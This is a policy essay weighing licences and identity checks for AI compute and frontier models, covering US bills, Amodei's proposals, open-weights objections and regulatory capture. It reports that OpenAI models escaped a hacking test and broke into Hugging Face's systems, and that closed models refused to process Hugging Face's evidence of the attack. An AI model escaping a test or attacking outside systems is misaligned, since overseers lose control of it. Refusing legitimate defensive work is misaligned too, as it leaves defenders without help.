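Supporters often point out that governments already license other dangerous technologies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He proposed regulating it roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with a regulator that could block or reverse a release that failed to meet the standards.

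The FAA approves an aircraft's design, the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilot. Many of its tests have clear pass marks. For instance, the maker of an airliner must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a general-purpose model could help make a weapon. Still, Congress began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, long before most modern standards existed, so a regulator can start with crude tests and improve them.

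The comparison with aircraft licensing fails for AI models that thousands of people have downloaded, because a regulator could not withdraw them. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The agency had approved the design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, so the licence did not prevent the disaster, but the grounding prevented a third crash. The grounding worked because an airliner needs permission to keep flying, and a regulator could stop a company's chatbot in the same way.

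Aviation has a category that resembles open development. An American can build an aeroplane at home for education or recreation without the design approval that an airliner's maker needs, as long as amateurs do most of the building. An inspector still examines the finished plane. The FAA can be less strict here because a home-built plane endangers few people. The same is presumably true of a student's small model, but it might not be true of a frontier model.

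Drug regulation is a better guide to timing. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it needs the FDA's approval, based on controlled trials. A government could likewise apply a light rule to training an AI model and a strict one to releasing it.

The FDA's record also includes a success. From 1960 its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In countries that allowed the drug, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, which lawsuits could not undo. But a drug trial tests whether one product helps with one illness. A language model has no fixed list of uses, so passing a test for one danger is little evidence about others. Review is also expensive. The FDA charges more than $4 million for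 a typical new drug, though it can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

Nuclear licensing is the closest comparison to compute licensing because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses materials as well as plants. An operator needs permission to possess enriched uranium, much as a developer might need permission to use a large cluster of chips. But uranium has few uses, while the same cluster can forecast the weather or train a chatbot, so a licence for chips needs a high threshold or some information about what the customer is doing.

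Opponents of licences can cite the nuclear industry's record. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed a company to build two reactors in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. High costs, weak demand for power and the Three Mile Island accident explain some of that gap, so licensing can't fairly be blamed for all of it. Universities kept their research reactors, and around thirty still operate. Congress had told the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation necessary on research reactors. That precedent is encouraging for academic AI developers, but it depended on a provision written into the law.

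### The idea in 2026

The most developed American bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses the word "license" but applies it to someone else. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and to add rules on containing models.

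The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would add duties as a developer gets richer:

- **Any developer of such a model** would publish a report when it deploys the model, and would tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and register.
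- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. These organisations are the ones that need a licence.

The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and its assessment would include risks from models that the developer uses only internally. It could lose its licence if it was not independent of the industry, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the bill, likes that this arrangement keeps detailed technical standards out of the law.

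Registration is the closest thing to a developer's licence. A large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did any of these unregistered. The statement resembles a KYC form, and a private company would have to name everyone who owned 5% or more of it. But the registration clause gives officials no grounds for rejecting a developer that completes the statement truthfully and pays the fee.

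The government could intervene in an emergency. According to PRIA, a site that tracks bills, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and violations would carry fines of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison.

The bill offers open developers some reassurance. Releasing weights may require a new risk assessment and report, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. The security requirement covers only "nonpublic" weights. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". That is true of the heavier duties, but the lightest ones have no revenue test. A non-profit that trained a large enough model would also have to report, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it didn't.

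The bill's definitions, reporting duties and registration clause use compute only to decide which models count as frontier models. The bill does not control access to compute or require cloud companies to check anyone.

Senators have discussed something closer to a release licence. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators were considering a duty on companies to design safe products. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. By 14 September they had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring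 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes another idea in the talks, which would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

A power to block is weaker than a licence requirement because a company can go ahead if officials are too slow or short of staff to veto it, whereas it would have to wait for a licence. The reported terms covered safe design and release but not access to chips. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but they did not ask for licences either (ARI, 2026). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026).

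Amodei then asked for more than the senators had discussed. His proposal of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is an essay with an "early outline" of legislation, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, called it a letter. It would require government agencies, or third parties that they license, to test frontier models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the most far-reaching part, which would let the government block a commercial release and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted a defined procedure for these decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

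Michael Parekh, a technology investor and commentator, sees Amodei's proposal as "a license to train". In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), he reasons that an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. He describes the agency's power fairly, but Amodei does not say that every developer must wait for approval, so the result may be closer to the FDA's rule for drug trials than to its rule for drug sales.

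The essay calls for blocking China's remote access to data centres, alongside the export licences that already restrict shipments of chips. For American companies, Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute they use to make models more capable. He now prefers to block models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards, because this approach would reward companies for making models safer. Lifland would rather cap the compute, partly because it is so hard to judge whether a model is safe enough. A cap would probably be easier to measure, but the government would have to go back to counting chips.

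Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which would be raised only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, the essay proposed no government role and no enforcement, although Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three and a half years earlier.

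## The objection from open developers

Open developers raise several complaints about KYC checks and licences, some of which apply only to licences. A KYC check can cost a volunteer group some money, reduce its privacy and perhaps cause it to lose its cloud account. A licence can do all of that, and can also make the group wait for permission or accept conditions that no publisher of weights could meet.

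| Burden | KYC check by a compute provider | Licence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, paid for out of little or no revenue | Yes, usually a small amount | Yes, possibly a very large amount |
| No company or owner to name | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal by a cautious provider | Yes | Yes, if the provider has to ask for the licence |
| Suspicion of foreign collaborators | Yes | Probably |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes |
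| Waiting before work can start | Only if the check runs late | Yes |
| Duties nobody can carry out once the weights are public | No | Yes, if officials include them |

### What an identity check can cost

A form takes about as long to fill in whether the customer is rich or poor. Suppose the documents and the provider's questions take up 20 hours of someone's time, worth $2,000. Larch, the imaginary startup with a $38 million chip bill, would hardly notice. A university group with donated chips and $200,000 in cash would lose the equivalent of 1% of its cash, which would be annoying but manageable. A licence application could cost far more, because it might require risk assessments, outside testing and legal advice. If those came to $1 million, Larch would pay 2.6% on top of its chip bill, while the university group would need five times its cash. These figures are invented, and the record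 of banks and online services is a better guide to real costs. Still, the example suggests that fixed cost is a weak objection to KYC checks but a strong one to licences that require expensive tests.

Some groups would struggle to pass a know-your-customer check because they have no registered company. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest language model of its type with public weights, which it had trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. It did not set up a non-profit until 2023. EleutherAI could not have given CoreWeave proof of incorporation, a list of directors or the name of anyone who owned 25% of it if CoreWeave had asked for them in 2021.

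Egan and Heim's full check would not have applied to it, because the training used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of their suggested threshold. BIS's 2024 draft had no such threshold for collecting identity details. Banking offers a partial solution. An American non-profit opening a bank account has to name a person who controls it, but not its owners, since it has none. A compute rule could likewise accept one named individual for an unincorporated group. That person would then answer to the provider for collaborators they might know only by username, and it isn't clear that anyone would agree to do this.

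Providers can also refuse customers that the rules allow them to serve. Suppose a provider expects to make $2,000 a year from a small research group with an unusual structure, and a thorough check on the group costs $3,000. The provider saves money by turning the group away, even if it thinks the group is harmless. The threat of a large fine for missing a bad customer gives it another reason to refuse. Banks call such refusals "de-risking". The customer may never learn the reason, and usually can't appeal a private company's decision.

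Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, met similar caution in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into its systems, an incident Amodei later cited. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* recounts that the leading American closed models refused to process Hugging Face's evidence of the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. The refusals came from content safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often KYC checks would turn away honest customers. A good identity check might even have helped by giving the closed companies a reason to trust Hugging Face. Still, the case helps explain why open developers dislike depending on someone else's judgement of who looks suspicious.

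Foreign collaborators make a project look suspicious more often than they make it dangerous. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part in BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022. A rule about beneficial owners would not cover nearly all such people, because contributing code or cleaning data does not give someone a stake in the customer. The risk profiles that Egan and Heim proposed could include them, because "strong links" to a country of concern would count against a customer.

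Officials still have a reason to look at foreign links. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used export-restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. China's embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded". If the allegation is true, checks on renters should detect this kind of use, but they would miss it if they ignored nationality and ownership. A rule could limit the damage to open projects by requiring checks only on the people who control or pay for the account, not on everyone who contributes.

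The privacy complaint, which the i2Coalition pressed in 2024, applies most directly to KYC checks. Many people work on open-source software under a pseudonym, some for good reasons, such as a hostile government or a disapproving employer. Egan and Heim's full check would end pseudonymity for a project's key people, and someone would have to store their identity details. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an attack on a firm handling its customer support might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

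Anyone who already pays a cloud company by card has given it a name and a billing address, so the extra loss of privacy is smaller than it first seems. A KYC rule adds identity documents, years of storage and the chance of a report to the government.

### What only a licence can do

Larch could start training before its provider had finished checking its identity, but under a licence it would have to wait for approval. If it had already reserved its 8,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, every day of waiting would cost it $480,000, and a 30-day review would cost $14.4 million. Larch could apply before signing the contract, but the chips might then be unavailable or more expensive by the time it was approved. A university with a fixed 60-day slot on a supercomputer would lose half of it to a 30-day review.

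An established company suffers less from the same delay, because it has older models to sell in the meantime. A deadline for officials, like the 30 days the FDA has to review a proposed drug trial, would reduce the harm from delay. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the free machine-learning course fast.ai, also objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would make newcomers ask permission before building anything as good as the best existing models, while the companies that built those models would already have them.

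Open developers can't meet some conditions by any deadline, such as a duty to watch for misuse and block offenders. OpenAI can do that with a chatbot it runs itself, but EleutherAI doesn't know who is using a model it has published. Howard went further, arguing that even if an open developer trained its model in the same way and on the same data as an approved closed one, it could never offer the same guarantees, because anyone could retrain the open model for another purpose.

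His critics accept the facts but draw the opposite conclusion. David Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas and was a lawyer until January 2025 at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) says that open developers cannot add new filters to models people have downloaded, and that users can easily remove the original safeguards. He expects developers to use this as an excuse, but rejects it: "difficulty is not an affirmative defense for breaking the law." On this view, anyone who chooses a form of release that makes mistakes impossible to correct should bear the consequences.

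Atkinson writes about copyright, contracts and privacy, and says nothing about who may rent chips. His principle works well for laws like those, which already bind everyone. It is less decisive for a licence that nobody has written yet, because a legislature can still choose whether to include a condition that amounts to a ban on open weights. A legislature that wants such a ban should have to defend it. But open developers need to do more than say they can't meet a condition; they also need to show that the public would be safe enough without it.

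Some conditions, such as a safety test before release, are harder to classify. An open developer can pay for a test and pass it, whereas a recall is impossible. But a fair test would treat open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because its owner's filters block dangerous requests. An open model with the same underlying abilities could fail, because examiners would have to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards.

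Howard's follow-up essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), suggests that monitoring duties could apply to deployment instead of release. Release means giving others the weights and code, and deployment means running a system that uses them. A company that offers a chatbot built on an open model can monitor its users, whoever trained the model, so a rule on deployment could hold that company responsible. This would still leave a gap, because someone who downloads the weights in order to commit a crime will not monitor his own use.

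Atkinson does offer a way out for researchers. He would exempt an institution from some legal duties if it met four conditions:

- it is a non-profit
- its main purpose is scientific research
- it allows only non-commercial use of what it publishes, and requires anyone who builds on it to share on the same terms
- it gives access only to verified researchers.

Few open projects would qualify. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which conflicts with the third and fourth conditions. Apertus, the model from two Swiss universities, allows commercial use. The fourth condition would also amount to a KYC check on everyone who downloads a model, which is much more than anyone has proposed for people who rent a few chips. Atkinson admits that his approach could make open development "prohibitively expensive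 and complex", but thinks supporters of open development have yet to show benefits that would justify exempting it.

### What the critics of 2023 were opposing

The best-known statements of the open developers' case date from 2023, when Altman and others were asking for licences. People now quote them against almost any rule on compute, including some rules the statements don't cover.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, argued that licences would not stop malicious developers, who would train models without them. To catch these developers, governments would need data centres to report customers who used a lot of compute. That might work for a time, but training keeps getting cheaper. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Regulators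 would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers, and eventually there would be too many to monitor.

Their example was Falcon, one of the best open language models of the day, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost at less than $1 million, but at the prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, its 553,000 chip-hours would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million before discounts. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure. A threshold aimed at only the most powerful models might be more feasible, they thought, but would work for a few years at most. At the pace of the image-classifier trend, the cost of a $100 million training run would take eight or nine years to fall to $1 million, which is slightly longer than they expected. The cost of training language models may be falling faster.

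They also warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single flaw would expose them all, and a job applicant the model rated poorly might be turned down by every employer using it. Those companies would also gain great influence over what people could say to a chatbot and what they came to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the lobbying for licences was itself regulatory capture.

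Their essay mentions reports from data centres only as a way to enforce licences. They did not consider a KYC check that left everyone free to train, and most of their argument doesn't apply to one, because it wouldn't limit anyone to a handful of approved models. Their point about falling costs still applies. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models, but lowering it will extend the check to the small developers that its supporters promised to leave alone.

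Howard's essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and his co-authors. He compares a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that the only way to be sure nobody misuses a powerful model would be to deny the public direct access and offer a restricted service instead. But people inside the company that built the model would still have full access. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and rivals would spend, bribe or steal to get the same access. Howard fears that this imbalance could end in violence.

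Howard's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If it turned out to be less powerful than he assumed, he wrote, licences would be unnecessary and might produce some regulatory capture, which would be a shame but "we can live with it". His opponents can use the same condition to argue that the more powerful models become, the worse it is to give them to everyone, including the few who want to do harm. Howard answers that most people would use them to protect one another. The disagreement is therefore about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face episode gives each side some support, since an open model helped contain the attack, and the attackers were closed models whose weights OpenAI had not published.

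Those attackers are also a problem for Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and one of them had not yet been released. Howard's 2024 definitions handle this fairly well. They count a company's internal use as deployment, so a rule on deployment could cover the test. But that rule would have to cover what companies do in private, which is close to what supporters of training licences want. Howard also relied on there being plenty of time, and quoted an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate looks much less reliable now than it did in 2023.

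Howard comes closer than the others to attacking checks on compute. He thought limits on training compute were unenforceable because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, and he warned that serious enforcement would mean watching personal machines. He drew here on Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who had studied ways of monitoring chips. Shavit himself had called such policing of citizens' computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". No KYC proposal discussed here includes it, and a cloud company can check a customer's passport without it. But if pooled training became good enough to replace data centres, regulators would have to either abandon the limits or start monitoring personal machines, which is what Howard warned about.

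Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is much less specific. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published it on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, and Narayanan. The statement calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power, but it does not name any licence, threshold or KYC rule as an example. The signatories say they disagree about how to release open models, and they list helping regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems" among their aims. A person could therefore sign the statement and also support reports on the largest training runs.

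### The open letter of July 2026

By 2026 the dispute had shifted to Chinese models. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights openly. Independent testers placed the model near one of Anthropic's strongest on several benchmarks. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites a report by Axios that the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 whether to block access to Chinese companies' open models. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of covertly training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Moonshot had denied such accusations a day earlier. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions on Chinese firms were possible if their distillation amounted to theft.

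Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump on 22 July to ask him not to ban Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few American suppliers. Two days later, much larger companies released their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA's first version had 25 signatories, including NVIDIA itself, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, by which time Amazon had also joined. EleutherAI and Prime Intellect, which organised the INTELLECT-1 training run, have signed too, but Anthropic has not.

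The signatories asked the government to:

- give startups and researchers more access to compute
- invest in shared datasets and testing tools
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with unlawful distillation through targeted laws and contracts, without broad limits on the technique.

Their argument about competition resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. Open weights let a hospital or a small business adapt a model and run it on its own machines without depending on one supplier, and they let outsiders look for flaws. They concede in the letter that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that closed models can also be stolen or fail, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

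The letter mentions neither KYC checks nor licences. The Trump administration was not planning to require licences at the time. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 had stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or releasing models. The letter is good evidence that a large part of the industry opposes bans on open weights, but it is almost worthless as evidence about identity checks, especially since several signatories rent out chips and one of them, Microsoft, had publicly called for KYC. Microsoft's signature is harder to reconcile with its 2023 plan for licensed data centres than with its support for KYC.

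Many signatories would also profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish model weights. Their financial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it makes the number of signatories less impressive. Atkinson had questioned two of the letter's main claims a year earlier. He observed that many businesses building products on other companies' models still chose closed ones, so open models had not ended the largest firms' dominance. He also doubted that open release could give the United States much of an edge over China, since China can download the same files.

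Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about access and competition, but did not accept that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests could be manageable or ruinous for an open developer, depending on who paid for them and whether examiners assumed that someone would remove the safeguards.

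The same day, Moonshot published K3's weights. American officials cannot recall that model, whatever they decide about releases by American developers. This strengthens the case for asking how much danger a new release would add beyond that of the models already in circulation. Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford proposed this test in 2023 and called the added danger "marginal risk". K3's release also shows how quickly the baseline for the test can shift, since officials would judge each new release against the models already published.

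### The "right to compute"

Some American states have tried to protect access to compute by law, starting with Montana in spring 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use "computational resources", which it defines broadly enough to cover chips, software, networks and cloud services. Government actions that infringe those rights by restricting private ownership or lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

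A compelling interest has to be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no way to achieve it that is less restrictive. The act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Courts use similar wording when a law limits a fundamental right, and governments often lose those cases.

If Montana required a permit to run more than 1,000 AI chips, a data-centre owner could challenge the rule, because the act lists permits, conditions and tests among the government actions it covers. The state would have to show that it was guarding against a serious danger and that no milder measure would work. If keeping records or reporting large customers would work nearly as well, the permit would be hard to defend. A duty to check customers' identities would be easier to defend, partly because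 it is milder and partly because the state could argue that it doesn't restrict lawful use at all. No court is known to have decided either question.

The act covers only state and local government and, by its own terms, does not override federal law. A federal KYC rule or licence would therefore still apply in Montana. The legislature could also repeal the act or pass a later law that contradicts it, unless a court agreed that the constitution already protected the right.

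The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has a model *Right to Compute Act* with much the same test. Other states have been slow to adopt it. ALEC Action wrote a letter supporting New Hampshire's HB 1124, hoping the state would become the second with such a law, but the bill was sent to "interim study" and did not become law in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it as of August. South Dakota has also considered a bill.

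Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* pointed out that such laws are convenient for companies building huge data centres, because they make it harder for states and cities to regulate them. Volunteers who rent their chips may benefit much less, because Montana's law restrains only the government. A cloud company can still close a customer's account if it decides the customer is too much trouble.

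## The argument that incumbents write rules in their own favour

Some open developers also distrust these proposals because of who makes them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks argues that this would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the accusation and Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones.

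Sacks calls this regulatory capture. His accusation combines four claims:

1. Regulators know less about AI than the leading companies do, so they rely on those companies for advice.
2. The companies recommend requirements that they already meet.
3. Meeting the requirements costs smaller rivals more, relative to their income.
4. Some of those rivals give up or never start.

The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, a company might get the rule it asked for and find that its rivals can also afford to comply.

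### Two theories from economics

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Keeping newcomers out is one of the most valuable things a government can do for an industry. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. Such a rule may earn a few firms millions while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it without much opposition from customers.

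Stigler thought that the largest firms sometimes lose. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones. The limits depended on the influence of the railways' opponents as well as that of the railways.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might want a rule that costs it money. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money immediately and may never get it back. If it raises their costs instead, they will sell less or charge more, and the firm can profit even if none of them closes. It gains as long as the market price rises by more than its own cost per sale does.

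Suppose every company selling a chatbot has to buy a safety certificate for $10 million a year. Each customer pays $100 a year and costs $80 to serve.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Yearly profit before the rule | $200 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the certificate per customer | $1 | $50 |
| Yearly profit after the rule, at the same price | $190 million | A loss of $6 million |

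The small firm closes. If half its customers move to the large firm, the large firm makes $192 million, still $8 million less than before the rule. It gains only if it can also raise its price by about 80 cents, which may be impossible if several other rich competitors have also bought the certificate.

An open developer is worse off than the small firm, because it earns nothing from people who download its model and so has no sales over which to spread the cost. Incumbents may also have more reason to target it. A free model limits what closed companies can charge, so removing it could raise prices by more than 80 cents.

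The theory needs an expensive rule, so it fits licences that require costly tests much better than identity checks.

### Who asked for licences, and who lobbied against them

Sam Altman and Microsoft called for licences in May 2023. OpenAI repeated the request the following month in a comment to the Commerce Department, but only for the most capable future models. In the same consultation, Google said it would rather leave AI to existing regulators, coordinated by the government's standards institute, than create a "Department of AI". IBM didn't want a new agency either. The incumbents disagreed, so it's hard to say that licences served incumbents in general, though they might still have served OpenAI and Microsoft.

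The best-known reply came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), its co-founder Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that bans on alcohol were supported both by Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. He thought that some people warning about AI were sincere, but that some chief executives stood to gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, later wrote in The Information that large technology companies had used the Senate's AI forums of late 2023 to promote licensing that would largely cut out competitors.

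The same companies have often lobbied against rules. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, as *TIME* revealed a month after Altman's appeal to the Senate. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules in February 2026.

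According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have in recent decades rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and large ones have more often exploited existing rules. The paper also warns that an AI regulator would attract lobbyists from professions that AI threatens, such as law, teaching and medicine. These lobbyists might want limits on AI that hurt open and closed developers alike.

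### How far the four claims hold for AI

The claim about expertise has the most support. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. This happened repeatedly in 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June. Khan (2026) observed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Washington was still searching for an approach at the time. Anthropic says federal policymakers wanted to know what its ideas would look like as a bill.

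The most direct study of this influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what would count as capture, which companies had influence and how they used it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. Seven thought officials deferred to the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

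The experts mostly worried that capture would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others, rather than with strict rules that shut out newcomers. The study is small, and it records what experts believed, not what changed any particular law. A channel that 15 people mentioned may matter less than one that seven mentioned. Still, the study suggests that the form of capture Sacks and Andreessen describe is the less likely one.

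There is some evidence that companies recommend rules they already follow. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency for frontier models, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. Complying therefore adds little to their costs. But a legislature that wants a minimum standard will often start with what careful companies do, and a law stops those companies from dropping the practice when money is short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason to start with disclosure: detailed rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

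Whether the rules cost rivals more depends on who is exempt, and Anthropic's proposals are the best test of that.

Leading AI companies would have large advantages even without rules, which makes it harder to tell whether rules keep rivals out. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, lists their control over computing, data, existing models and ways of reaching customers. If few new companies appear after a law passes, the price of chips may be a better explanation than the law. Corrigan also notes that governments can open up a market. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents free of charge, and economists credited it with a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications.

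Identity checks could add slightly to the advantages Corrigan describes. Google, Microsoft and Amazon train models as well as renting out chips, so under Egan and Heim's scheme a startup might have to tell a competitor who its key people are and what it wants the chips for. A rule forbidding providers to share this information with their own AI developers could limit the harm.

Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and the restaurant trade has no equivalent to open-source developers, who give away copies of their models.

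### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The draft never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that it put the company's published ideas into legislative language.

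The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, both set the threshold ten times higher. Compute alone would make someone a "frontier developer", and a $500 million revenue test apparently determines which large companies would have heavier duties. The biggest laboratories would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days.

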